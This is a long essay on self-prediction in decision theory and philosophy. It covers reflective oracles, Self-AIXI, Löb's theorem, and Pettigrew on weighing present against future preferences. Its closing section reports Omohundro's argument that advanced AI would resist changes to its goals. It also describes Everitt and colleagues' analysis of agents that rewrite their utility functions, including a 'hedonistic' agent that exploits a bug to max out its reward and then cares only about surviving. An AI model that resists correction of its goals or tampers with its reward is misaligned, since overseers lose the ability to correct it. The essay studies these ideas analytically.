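Most people react to forecasts less sharply than A. Suppose a man hears a forecast, p, of the chance that he will skip tomorrow's run, and that hearing it changes the actual chance to 0.9 − 0.5p. If he hears 0.8, he makes an effort and the chance falls to 0.5, so the forecast is wrong. A forecast of 0.6 is right, because the chance after he hears it is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. A forecast that stays true after the person hears it always exists if the person's reaction changes with the forecast without sudden jumps.

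A's reaction does jump. It is certain to go left if the forecast chance of left is below one half, and certain to go right if it is above. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that randomness can fill the gap. They defined a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs which can themselves consult the device. Each question has the form "Is the chance that program M outputs 1 greater than p?" For any program that is sure to finish, the oracle follows these rules:

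- If the chance is greater than p, it always answers yes.
- If the chance is less than p, it always answers no.
- If the chance is exactly p, it may answer at random.

Suppose A asks the oracle whether A's chance of going left is greater than one half, and goes left only if the answer is no. Always answering yes would be wrong, because A would then never go left, and always answering no would be wrong, because A would then always go left. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, A's chance of going left is exactly one half, so the third rule allows the random answer.

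The result can be a probability other than one half. If A asks whether its chance of going left is greater than 0.7, and again goes left only if the answer is no, the oracle has to answer yes 30 per cent of the time, so A goes left 70 per cent of the time.

The oracle gives A the correct probability of each choice, but doesn't reveal which choice A will make on a particular occasion. A program can find these values to any precision by asking the oracle whether the probability is above one half, then above one quarter or three quarters, depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions narrow it down to within about a thousandth.

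An agent can also use the oracle to make decisions without simulating itself. In an example from Fallenstein and colleagues, one option pays $20 and the other $15. On a utility scale where these are worth 1 and 0.75, they would have the agent ask about a small program that outputs 1 with a chance of

(utility of the second option − utility of the first + 1) / 2

which is (0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375. The agent asks whether this chance is greater than one half, and takes the second option if the answer is yes. The answer is no, so it takes the $20. When several agents choose in this way and affect each other's results, they play a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy. In Matching Pennies, each plays heads half the time.

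No ordinary program can do everything a reflective oracle does, because a contrarian agent could run that program and do the opposite of what it predicts. But *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) builds on an earlier proof that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. This means a program can produce a series of estimates that get as close as you like to the oracle's answer probabilities, but nobody can tell at any given stage how close they are.

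### An agent that predicts itself instead of planning

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses and gives more weight to those that predict well. It can count on learning the truth only if the truth is on the list. When such learners play a game against each other, each one's list therefore has to include the strategies that the others actually follow. Those strategies are best responses to the others' lists, and the best response to a list is often too complicated to be on it. Economists call this difficulty the grain of truth problem, after a 1993 paper by Kalai and Lehrer.

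Kalai and Lehrer found a simple solution for a prisoner's dilemma that the players repeat forever. Each strategy they consider cooperates until a set date or until another player stops cooperating, and then never cooperates again. The best response to opponents who use such strategies is another strategy of the same kind. But the solution works only for one game that the players already know.

Wyeth and colleagues solved the problem with a much larger list, which contains every strategy that a program with access to a reflective oracle can follow. This includes all computable strategies and the best responses to beliefs about the list. They proved that some limit-computable strategies come close to best responses in any computable game, even if the players don't know at the start which game they are in. For any margin, however small, the chance that a player is within that margin of a best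 response approaches 1 as the game goes on.

The same problem arises when an agent predicts itself. Hutter had earlier described AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. It plans by searching through its possible future actions. Even with only two possible actions at each step, there are over a million sequences of twenty actions, before counting the ways the environment might respond.

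In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which searches only over its next action and predicts the later ones. It chooses the action a that maximises

Q(h, a)

where h is everything that has happened so far, and Q is the total reward the agent expects if it takes a now and afterwards acts as it predicts it will. It predicts its own chance of taking an action b after a history h as

ζ(b | h) = Σ w(π | h) · π(b | h)

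Here each π is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history, and w(π | h) is the weight the agent gives, after history h, to the possibility that it is following π. The weight grows if π has matched the agent's past actions. Self-AIXI therefore predicts its behaviour from its past actions, much as a person does in reference class forecasting.

Suppose such an agent can take a job worth 4, or start a course worth 10 if the agent finishes it and 0 if it drops out. A planner that assumes it will finish chooses the course. If Self-AIXI gives itself only a 30 per cent chance of finishing, it values the course at 3 and takes the job. This forecast is too pessimistic, because once on the course it would compare 10 with 0 and finish. To correct the forecast, it needs experience of similar situations in which it carried on. Catt and colleagues proved that, under certain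 conditions, Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's.

Self-AIXI's beliefs about itself can be consistent only if its real policy is among the policies it considers. But its real policy is to choose the best action given all of those policies, so it may be too complicated to be one of them. Catt and colleagues raised this question, and Wyeth and colleagues answered it by using a reflective oracle to construct a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

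This shows that an agent can predict itself and act on the prediction without contradiction, but nobody could build this one exactly. Like the oracle, it is limit-computable, so a program could approximate it more and more closely but could not compute how large the remaining error was.

### Trusting a later self's reasoning

An agent that leaves part of a plan to its later self has to trust that self's reasoning. For example, an agent might take an action only after proving, in some formal system, that the action is safe. Before it can hand over to a successor that uses the same system and rule, it has to either check every future action or prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe, which in effect means proving that its own system's proofs are trustworthy.

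A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this impossible. It applies to any formal system that can handle basic arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if this system can prove S, then S is true", it can already prove S. A system that could prove that if-then claim for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including "setting off the bomb is safe".

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in 2013 as the Löbian obstacle. An agent can certify a successor that uses a weaker system, but that successor can only certify one with a still weaker system. The same difficulty arises when an agent tries to prove that rewriting itself is safe. The obstacle rules out only a general proof. The agent can still check the successor's proofs one at a time, or be confident in the successor without a proof, as people are when they leave a decision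 until tomorrow.

Löb's theorem also causes trouble for an agent that tries to prove things about its own choice. *Embedded Agency* discusses an agent choosing between $5 and $10. If the agent proves that it will take the $5, it can also prove "if I take the $10, I get nothing", because in ordinary logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. It then takes the $5 because of that second statement. Löb's theorem implies that some agents that choose by searching for such proofs would find this one.

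*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. These can include statements about what a program will output, so a courier who reasoned this way could estimate how likely she was to choose each route while she was still comparing them.

The algorithm's probabilities work like prices in a betting market. If they kept failing to reflect a pattern in the statements, someone who noticed the pattern could keep making money by betting against the algorithm. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no efficiently computable betting strategy can win unlimited amounts from the algorithm while risking only a limited amount.

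They also proved that the algorithm learns to trust its later judgement. Assuming that it will later give a statement a probability above 0.9, it already gives the statement a probability of about 0.9 or more. It can also handle self-defeating forecasts, such as a statement that is true exactly if the algorithm gives it a probability below 0.5 on a certain day. As that day is set later, the algorithm's probability for the statement approaches 0.5, which is also where the contrarian agent settles.

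Logical induction avoids the Löbian obstacle by giving up certainty. The algorithm is computable but much too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run. Logical induction is also a theory of belief, so it doesn't by itself determine how an agent should choose.

### Whether deliberation leaves room for prediction

Some philosophers think a person making a choice shouldn't assign a probability to what she will choose. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, calls this the "no probabilities for acts" principle and traces it to his own 1977 paper. Isaac Levi expressed a similar idea in the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

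One argument for the principle is that such a probability would be useless. In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White gives the example of someone who is wondering whether to get up and thinks she will probably stay in bed. If she treats this as a reason to get up and decides to do so, she is no longer likely to stay in bed, and her reason disappears. It makes no more sense as a reason to stay in bed, since she can prove the prediction wrong by getting up.

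Spohn's 1977 paper also argued from betting odds, which philosophers often use to measure how probable a person thinks something is. Suppose a woman values an evening at home at $10 and a party at $7. Someone offers her an even bet that she will go to the party, with a stake of $5. Winning would make the party worth $12 to her, so she accepts and goes. Someone else offers her ten to one, with a stake of 10 cents. Winning would raise the value of the party only to $8, so she refuses and stays at home. She accepts the worse odds because only the size of the prize matters to her, so the odds she accepts don't measure how likely she thought she was to go.

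Rabinowicz (2002) examined both arguments and concluded that an agent can predict a choice while deliberating about it. According to Spohn, Rabinowicz considered the argument from uselessness the stronger one. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) rejected the main arguments that deliberation excludes self-prediction and defended assigning probabilities to one's options while choosing between them.

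The betting argument shows that a bet can change the choice it is supposed to measure. Economists had the same problem when they considered paying people to forecast their gym visits correctly. They found other ways to ask, rather than concluding that people had no expectations. The argument from uselessness is better, but it shows only that a person shouldn't base her present choice on her probability of making it, not that she can't have such a probability.

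White accepts the argument from uselessness, but points out that it applies only to the choice a person is making now. Suppose a man is wondering whether to call his mother on Mother's Day, and his record suggests that he will say something cruel once they are talking. This prediction is about a later choice, so he can use it to decide whether to call. If a kind call is worth 10, a cruel one −20 and no call 0, he should call only if he thinks the chance that he will stay kind is above two thirds. All the forecasts a planner needs for a precommitment are about later choices, and Levi stressed that his thesis doesn't exclude them.

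White doesn't think comparing expected values is enough, though, because it can allow people to profit from their own faults. He imagines Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets and has just learned one about a friend. Pierre expects to reveal it sooner or later, so he decides to tell it now, when it will impress a popular crowd. In another version, Pierre tells the secret now because he would otherwise blurt it out when it would do the friend more harm. White accepts Pierre's reasoning only in the second version. He proposes that people shouldn't use a predicted failing to gain something they would have to give up if they were more reliable.

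### Being certain and still having to decide

In *Prediction and Decision*, a draft paper, Hieronymi (2026) argues that a person can be certain what she will choose and still have to choose it. She distinguishes between the question of whether I will do something, which I answer using evidence, and the question of whether to do it, which I answer using reasons for acting. For example, a tennis player might predict that she will lose after considering how good her opponent is, but deciding to lose would involve considering what she would gain by it.

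Knowing whether you will do something doesn't settle whether to do it. Hieronymi imagines neuroscientists who put a chip in your brain and tell you truthfully that it will make you go for a walk at lunchtime. To make you walk intentionally, they have to make you decide to walk, and believing that they will succeed isn't the same as making that decision.

One objection is that people are certain of their choices only when they have already made them. A woman who says she is sure she will marry her partner has probably decided to. Hieronymi replies with a case where the certainty comes from someone else. A woman is considering whether to adopt a child, and a friend who knows her well is confident that she will. The woman trusts her friend and believes it too, but she hasn't yet seen for herself why she should adopt, so she still has to think it through. She doesn't need to put the friend's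 prediction out of her mind to do this.

Another objection is that a person can't decide about something unless she thinks the future is open. Hieronymi answers that it has to be open only in the sense of depending on her decision. She gives the contrasting example of a genetic condition that has a 30 per cent chance of becoming fatal whatever the patient does. The patient has nothing to decide, even though the outcome is uncertain. The woman does have a decision to make, because her adoption, though certain, will happen only if she decides on it.

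The adoption case is convincing, and it is consistent with the diagonal argument because the woman doesn't want to defy her friend's forecast. But the example of the agent that proved it would take the $5 shows that certainty can cause problems if it affects how an agent evaluates the options it expects to reject. The woman must be able to judge what not adopting would be like, even though she is sure she will adopt.

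### Models that include the decision itself

In Spohn's 2012 paper, an agent assigns no probabilities to the options it is choosing between now, but it can predict its later acts. Spohn's reflexive decision models add decision situations to the acts and events of ordinary decision models. A decision situation is the combination of beliefs and desires that leads to a decision and causes an act. An agent can predict what it will do next week by predicting which decision situation it will be in.

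A decision can also have effects apart from the act it leads to. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983), a scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention at midnight, and you get the money whether or not you then drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, and since you can foresee this, it seems you can't sincerely intend to.

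In Spohn's model, a decision made before midnight causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. Among the possible decisions, you should prefer the one that leads to $10,000 and a few hours of illness. But being decided, as he defines it, includes refusing to reconsider. His solution therefore resembles resolute choice and is open to similar objections, since you can still ask yourself at noon why you should drink.

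He applies the same idea to Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone, or both it and an open box that contains $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they cause, is usually taken to recommend both boxes, because your act can't change what is already in them. But if the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000.

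Spohn had supported taking both boxes since 1976. He now argues that your decision can influence both your act and the prediction, if you were committed to taking one box before the predictor made its forecast. He accepts that it sounds strange to say someone was committed all along without having thought about it, and calls this the weak part of his account.

He doesn't think agents should treat every correlation as a reason. Suppose a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. Someone with the desire gains nothing by resisting it, because she can't change her genes. But if the desire itself caused cancer, a rational person would avoid having the desire and wouldn't smoke.

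Each of Spohn's models of these two puzzles contains only one decision. For longer plans, he suggests starting with the last decision and working backwards, as in Strotz's consistent planning, but letting the agent settle several acts at once when that is better. He gives no complete rule for choosing in such cases, and writes that he thinks nobody knows one.

In the LessWrong post *Reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem*, Kennaway makes the broader claim that no reflexive decision theory is generally accepted. He defines such a theory as one that can use information about an agent's own future decisions in making those decisions. He rejects excluding this information, because negotiators have to consider what others expect them to do, and programmers have held contests between programs that can read each other's code.

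Kennaway compares the problem to Bertrand Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that aren't members of themselves. Mathematicians dealt with that paradox by restricting which sets can exist, and he hopes for a similar principle about decisions. That principle would have to rule out impossible devices, which he thinks may include Kavka's brain scanner, while allowing the self-knowledge that people use.

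One reader thought a fully consistent theory was probably impossible, since self-reference so often leads to contradiction. Kennaway replied that much of the self-reference in arithmetic and set theory is consistent. Reflective oracles partly support his reply, because agents that use them can predict themselves and each other without contradiction. But the agents that Fallenstein and colleagues built from them follow causal decision theory, so this work doesn't settle whether an agent should take one box or two in Newcomb's problem.

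## Whose preferences a long-term plan should serve

Even if a woman could correctly predict all her future feelings, wishes and choices, she would still have to decide whether her plans should satisfy the preferences she has now or the ones she will have later.

Suppose someone is choosing between two careers. Today she rates career A 8 and career B 5. She knows that working in B would change her values until she rated B 10, while working in A would leave her values as they are. Her present ratings favour A, but the ratings she would give each career while working in it favour B, by 10 to 8.

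She could compromise by giving her later self a weight of w and her present self a weight of 1 − w. If the chance that B changes her values is s, B is worth

(1 − w) · 5 + w · [s · 10 + (1 − s) · 5] = 5 + 5ws

Both selves rate A 8, so B is the better choice only if ws is above 0.6. If she weights the two selves equally, B is worth at most 7.5, and she should choose A however sure she is that she would change. If she gives her later self a weight of 0.8, she should choose B once s is above 0.75. A better forecast can improve her estimate of s, but it doesn't determine w.

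The calculation assumes that both selves use the same scale. If she just rated things more generously later, so that a later 10 meant no more than a 7 does today, B could never be worth more than 7 on today's scale. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, notes that some philosophers doubt whether anyone can compare the ratings of two selves, even when both belong to one person.

The reason her rating would rise also matters. Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change* (2023) distinguishes between changes that come from learning something about the world and more fundamental changes in what a person wants. If she expects to discover that B is more varied than it looks, she should already rate it higher. The case is harder if she knows what the job is like and would come to care about different things.

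Pettigrew gives the example of Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. Police work would frustrate her now, but she would probably come to value conformity more if she did it. He cites research by Bardi and colleagues (2014) on how people's values come to fit their work, and takes it to show that police training itself causes the change. Such research could help Aneri predict how her values would change, but she would still have to decide how much weight to give the preferences she might have as a police officer.

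### Today's preferences or tomorrow's

The best reason to let present preferences decide is that a person who would drop her values whenever others were easier to satisfy hardly seems to have held them. Suppose a woman in an oppressive society, which she now rates 2, can either campaign against the oppression or train herself to approve of it. If she campaigns, she will rate her society 4. If she trains herself, it will still be a 2 by her present values, but she will come to rate it 9. Under a rule that counts only later preferences, she should learn to approve. Pettigrew finds that conclusion intolerable, and points out that averaging past, present and future selves equally can lead to it too. Here the averages are (2 + 2 + 9) / 3 = 4.33 for learning to approve and 4 for campaigning.

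Derek Parfit's case of the Russian nobleman, which Pettigrew retells, also seems to favour the earlier self. Pyotr, a young socialist who will inherit large estates, signs a document that will give the land to the peasants. Only his wife, Anna, can cancel it, and he makes her promise not to, even if he later asks. By the time he inherits, he has lost his ideals and asks her to cancel the document. Parfit thinks Anna should refuse.

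But the rule that present preferences decide doesn't settle what Anna should do, because she has heard from both the young Pyotr and the older one. Under that rule, the young Pyotr should bind himself and the older one should try to escape. Parfit argues that the older Pyotr is, in an ethically important sense, a different person, so he can't release Anna from a promise she made to the young one. If so, it is unclear why the young man may decide what happens to the older man's inheritance. Strotz had the same difficulty with his family of brothers. Readers may also side with the young Pyotr because they like his cause. If a young reactionary had made his wife promise never to let him give the land away, and he later became a socialist, fewer people would want her to refuse him.

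Other cases support serving the later self, who has to live with the result. A post on OUPblog describes a hypothetical one-year pass to Disney World that becomes valid when the buyer turns 80. Someone who loves Disney World today would waste his money on the pass if he expected not to care for the park by then. Pettigrew recalls telling his brother, who loathed broccoli, that he might learn to like it. His brother replied that he would then end up eating broccoli, which he hated. The joke is that he was judging a future meal by his present taste.

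A defender of present preferences can answer that people want their later selves to enjoy themselves, so present preferences already take later ones into account. Pettigrew replies by distinguishing a person's "local" values, which change over her life, from the "global" values she should use to make decisions. The person still has to work out how much weight each set of local values should have in her global ones. If she gave later values no weight, she would also have a reason to stop her values from changing, a tendency known as goal preservation.

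### Looking for something that stays fixed

The broccoli-hater may value the same thing throughout, the pleasure of eating, even as the foods that give him pleasure change. Pettigrew compares this to a change in exchange rates. If £10 buys more than $10 on Monday and less on Friday, a person who wants pounds on Monday and dollars on Friday has wanted purchasing power all along. A single, deeper utility function would then cover both days, so neither self's preferences would have to give way to the other's.

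This works well for food and theme parks, but it is harder to say what stays fixed when someone changes career. Pettigrew thinks the most natural answer is that she always values getting what she prefers at the time. But this answer makes B the better choice because 10 is more than 8, so it has the same drawbacks as deciding by her later preferences.

It also fails for Chinara, who longs to have written a novel. She doesn't care for the process of writing, and she knows that authors stop caring about having written a book once they finish it. She would never have what she wants while she wants it, so on this view the project is worthless. Yet Pettigrew thinks she could rationally write the novel, because every day she would be working towards something she valued at the time.

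Some people also have preferences about their preferences. Giang values seriousness, not frivolity, but he would like to value frivolity a little more and expects to if he spends time with his friend Gail. Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006) proposed something close to letting such higher-order preferences decide. That would favor spending time with Gail, but higher-order preferences can change too. A man may be glad that he doesn't want children, then become a father and be glad that he does. Pettigrew also sees no reason why the higher-order preference should always win, since Giang could instead make peace with his seriousness.

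The most ambitious version holds that there are objective facts about value, and that a person's preferences express her opinion of them. On this view, an author who no longer cares about having written a novel has changed her mind about how worthwhile it is. Pettigrew accepts that some such facts exist, for example that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger. But he doubts that there is a fact about exactly how much better self-direction is than conformity, and the theory would need such a fact to choose a career for Aneri.

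### Averaging over selves

Pettigrew himself treats a person as something like a committee, whose members are her past, present and future selves. For each way her life might go, she takes a weighted average of the ratings that the selves in that life would give it. She then chooses the option with the highest expected value,

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) · Σ αᵢ · Uᵢ(s)

where P(s | a) is the probability she now gives to state s if she does a, Uᵢ(s) is the rating that the self at time i gives to how things turn out in s, and αᵢ is the weight of that self. The career formula is a simple case with two selves.

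In one version of Aneri's choice, she would always rate conservation 6. She has always rated police work 2, but would come to rate it 18 if she did it. She should then join the police if her future self's preferences get more than a quarter of the weight, since (6 − 2) / (18 − 2) = 1/4. If she would come to rate police work only 7, they would need more than 0.8 of the weight. Pettigrew first describes the advantage of police work as very slight, in which case they would need nearly all of it.

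To decide how much weight each self should get, Pettigrew uses Parfit's idea that selves can be more or less closely connected. He suggests that a self should count for more if it shares more of the present self's memories, beliefs and values, or if the present self has benefited from its sacrifices. He illustrates why shared values matter with the case of Fernando, who can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that when he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children.

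Suppose Fernando now rates giving the money away 8 and keeping it 5, but will rate them 3 and 9 once he retires. If his present self gets a weight of 0.8 and his retired self 0.2, the weighted total is 7 for giving and 5.8 for keeping, so he should bind himself to giving. But if his retired self would rate keeping the money 30, the total for keeping would rise to 10 and he should keep it. It seems wrong for him to give way just because his later self will be more extreme. Pettigrew proposes giving a later self less weight the more extreme it becomes.

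The OUPblog post objects that if a person's values count for less the further they are from her present ones, she will never choose anything she expects to change her values greatly, even when she thinks the new values would be perfectly reasonable. She will be "stuck in a small circle" of what she values now.

Weights that depend on the present self also shift over time, so a person may reverse her own decisions. Pettigrew imagines someone who pays for a ticket to *Hamilton* in the morning, when *In the Heights* is free, but prefers *In the Heights* by the afternoon. Unless she is resolute enough to keep to her morning choice, she pays again to swap and ends up with the ticket she could have had for free. He argues that this doesn't make her irrational, because her morning and afternoon selves would judge the outcome differently and there is no neutral self to settle the matter. Even if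 he is right, his argument doesn't help a planner whose project needs ten years of steady work. Giving all selves equal weight would prevent such reversals, but it can also imply that people should learn to approve of oppression.

In a 2014 blog post, *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*, Pettigrew had let the weight given to each self depend on what is being valued. For momentary pleasures, only the rating of the self who experiences them counts, so the 80-year-old's rating of Disney World is the one that matters. For moral questions, only the present self's judgements count, so a liberal who expects to become illiberal should still choose a liberal immigration policy for twenty years from now. For lasting concerns such as friendship and work, the ratings of the present self and every future self count.

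This model explains why Disney World and the nobleman seem to call for opposite rules. Applied to the two careers, it favours whichever values will last longest. If the woman would rate B at 5 for her first two years in it and at 10 for the next twenty, its average rating would be about 9.5, compared with 8 for A.

The philosopher L. A. Paul objected to this in the comments on the post. She described a woman who is happily childless and doesn't want to become a parent, but would value being a parent if she became one. Pettigrew answered that the model ranks the two options equally if she would value parenthood exactly as much as she now values being childless, and that she should have a child if she would value it twice as much. Paul replied that rationality would then require the woman to replace herself with a kind of person she doesn't want to be. By 2018 Pettigrew also worried about theories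 that make it too easy to abandon one's values, and he gave the present self's values a larger role.

### Experiences that cannot be valued in advance

Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises the further problem that the woman may be unable to know how she would rate parenthood. As Pettigrew explains, Paul distinguishes experiences that change a person's values from experiences that teach her something she could learn in no other way. A scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room can know all the physics of colour without knowing what it is like to see red. Paul argues that becoming a parent is similar for some people, however many books they read or friends' children they look after.

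To choose by expected utility, a person has to know how much she values each outcome. If the value of being a parent depends partly on what it is like, and she can't know what it is like until she is one, she can't do the calculation. Paul concludes that she can't choose rationally in the usual way. The argument applies to theories of how to deliberate, but not to theories that evaluate a choice only by whether the chosen option was in fact the best by the person's own values.

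Paul suggests choosing for the sake of discovery instead. Someone who has never tasted durian, a fruit that people tend to love or hate, can't know whether she will enjoy it, but she may know how much she values finding out. She could likewise ask whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like. Pettigrew objects that this leaves out almost everything else she cares about, such as the moral value of the outcome and her long-term goals. Not knowing what the experience is like doesn't by itself give her a reason to ignore the things she does know.

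He and several other philosophers prefer to treat the unknown utility like any other unknown. A person who doesn't know whether it will rain can still decide about an umbrella by giving rain a probability, and she can do the same for her own ratings. Pettigrew supposes, purely for illustration, that 10 per cent of parents rate parenthood 10, 60 per cent rate it 3 and 30 per cent rate it −12. A woman who expects to be like other parents can calculate

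0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8

If she rates remaining childless 0, she should remain childless, although she would probably be glad to be a parent. *Uncertain preferences in rational decision* (2020) also argues that uncertainty about preferences should play the same role in decisions as uncertainty about facts. Its notes consider someone who probably wants another child. Acting on that preference may be a mistake if it would be weak and the opposite preference would be strong.

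We can use the same figures to estimate the value of better evidence. If the woman could find out beforehand which group she would belong to, she would become a parent only if her rating would be 3 or 10, and could expect 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8. She can't be certain of her group, but she can get better evidence by talking to parents who resemble her.

Paul accepts that a person can form such probabilities, but thinks that someone who relies on them gives up making the decision herself. Her life would follow what Paul calls "Big Data or Big Morality", and she would be alienated from her own choice. Pettigrew replies that the woman consults other parents because their reports are evidence about her own values, so she is not like someone who copies a moral opinion for lack of courage. He seems right, since a person who asks her sister how she found motherhood doesn't usually feel that her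 sister is deciding for her.

Sarah Moss (2018) raises a different doubt. The woman belongs to many groups, such as adoptive parents or parents with relatives nearby, whose ratings may differ greatly from the average. Moss argues that a probability based on one broad group therefore isn't knowledge, and that a probability must be knowledge to be a reason for a high-stakes choice. Pettigrew points out that the same would apply to a doctor who chooses a treatment because it cures 98 per cent of patients. Moss's argument is thus a reason to look for closer comparisons in any serious decision, transformative or not.

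The woman can use probabilities to handle her uncertainty about whether she would give a rating of −12, 3 or 10 as a parent. But if she would give different ratings today, she still has to decide how much weight to give her later self's ratings.

### Expected beliefs and expected desires

People rarely worry about whether to act on their present or their future beliefs. The reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984, would explain why. It requires a person's present degree of belief to equal the degree she expects, on average, to have later. If she thinks she is equally likely to be 60 or 70 per cent confident tomorrow that it will rain on Saturday, she should be 65 per cent confident today. Her present beliefs then already take into account what she expects to believe later.

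The principle has exceptions. Pettigrew describes someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms and knows that in ten minutes he will be confident that he is floating in outer space. He shouldn't start believing it now. Even a reasonable later belief may not deserve deference. Suppose the evidence about a stock-market crash allows any probability from 0.44 to 0.47. A woman who assigns a probability of 0.45 and knows that she will drift to 0.46 without learning anything new has no reason to adopt 0.46 now.

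A later belief matters as evidence about the truth, and its weight depends on how reliable it is. Pettigrew adapts an example by Titelbaum and Kopec in which a person and nine of her future selves all judge the same claims. On each claim, nine of the ten are right and one is wrong, but which one is wrong varies unpredictably, so she is 90 per cent confident in her own judgement. If she learns that one of the others, picked at random, disagrees with her, her confidence should fall to 50 per cent. If that self agrees, she can be certain.

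A similar principle for desires would require a person to rate each option now as she expects to rate it later. In the career example, this means setting w to 1. The principle makes sense if her desires are opinions about objective value. Pettigrew imagines Effie, who is 20 and thinks a career in the army is equally likely to be worth 9 or 1, so she rates it 5. At 30, she will be 90 per cent sure of one value or the other and will rate it 8.2 or 1.8. The average of those is 5, so her present and expected ratings agree. By the same reasoning, a woman who was certain that working in B would teach her that it was worth 10 should not have rated it 5.

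The case for deferring to a later self's desires is much weaker if there are no objective values to discover. Deferring to its beliefs makes sense because both selves aim to believe what is true and the later self has usually seen more evidence, but their desires have no such common aim. Pettigrew compares this to one member of a group deciding for everyone. The others can't complain of unfairness if she uses her own beliefs after taking theirs into account, but they can if she uses only her own desires, because she has ignored what they care about. A later self's desires therefore give it a claim to a share in the decision, but they don't show that the present self is mistaken.

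People sometimes defer to later desires by telling themselves "I'll be glad I did it." Elizabeth Harman (2009) asked why this seems a good reason to go for a run but a bad one in other cases. In Pettigrew's version of such a case, Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, she will have a different child without that risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will love that child and be glad she didn't wait.

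Pettigrew thinks this reasoning has two faults. It ignores Deborah's strong present preference for waiting, and it overlooks that she would love either child equally. Her later ratings therefore favour neither option, so he thinks her present preference should decide.

It also makes the wrong comparison. Suppose someone is choosing between a bleak novel and a cheerful one. If she read the bleak one, she would then rate having read it 3 and having read the cheerful one instead 1. If she read the cheerful one, she would rate having read it 9 and having read the bleak one instead 6. She would be glad of either choice, but if she has no preference now, she should read the cheerful one, because 9 is more than 3. The 1 and the 6 shouldn't affect her decision, because each is a rating of the book she would not have read.

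Regret can mislead in the same way. In another of Pettigrew's examples, one pill makes a person love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, while another makes her hate both, but hate chocolate slightly less. She can have the first pill with sorbet or the second with chocolate. If she takes the first, she will wish she had chocolate, and if she takes the second, she will be glad she has chocolate instead of sorbet. She should still take the first, because she would rather love her dessert than hate it.

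## Artificial agents that can change their own goals

A program that can edit its own code might be able to do far more than the little a person can do to keep their present values from changing. *The Basic AI Drives*, by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007), argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would preserve their goals by protecting their utility functions from modification.

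Suppose a robot cares only about winning at chess, and someone tries to make it value checkers too. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro argues that the robot would resist, because it would then play less chess. The robot would value checkers after the change, but it judges the change by the utility function it has now. In the earlier example of choosing between two careers, this amounts to setting w, the weight of the later self, to 0.

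If the argument holds, such an agent can easily predict what it will prefer in ten years, which people find very hard, because its utility function will be the same as it is today. It could still be wrong about what will happen to it or what it will do.

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro allows for exceptions, such as an odd utility function that rewards an agent for the time it spends with a utility function of zero. An agent short of memory might also delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. And an agent might give itself a desire for revenge and show this to its enemies to deter them.

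An agent may also accept a change to its goals under threat. Suppose that, by the chess robot's present utility function, its future is worth 5 if nobody interferes, 2.5 if it has to spend half its time on checkers, and 0 if its owner destroys it. If the owner will destroy it unless it accepts the change to checkers, it should accept, because it protects its utility function only as a means of winning at chess.

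### Three ways of judging a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, tested the argument mathematically. At each step, their agent chooses an action and also the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. It can make any change at any time, so a proof that it will avoid harmful changes also covers agents with less control over themselves. The agent maximises the expected value of

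Σ γᵏ · u(history up to step k)

where k counts the steps from now and γ is a discount factor below 1. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent, which differ in the u they use and in how they predict their later actions:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but predicts its later actions as if its present policy would stay in charge whatever it did to itself.
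- A realistic agent uses its present utility function and predicts that a changed self will act differently.

In an example from the paper, an agent that plays chess by typing its moves discovers a bug. Typing a certain command replaces its utility function with one that always gives the maximum of 1. Suppose a win is worth 1 and anything else 0, each step is one game, the agent wins half its games, and γ is 0.9. Continuing to play is then worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. If the agent uses the bug, it will finish the current game as usual, then stop trying and never win again.

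| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of using the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent uses the bug because every later step will then count as a 1. Everitt and colleagues proved that switching to a utility function that gives every step a 1 is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. This agent follows the rule that only later preferences count, the same rule that implied, in the earlier example, that a woman should train herself to approve of oppression. In the worst case, the agent would then care only about surviving to keep receiving its constant reward.

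Like a naive planner, the ignorant agent expects to keep acting as it does now. It is therefore indifferent between keeping its program and damaging it, and may damage it by accident.

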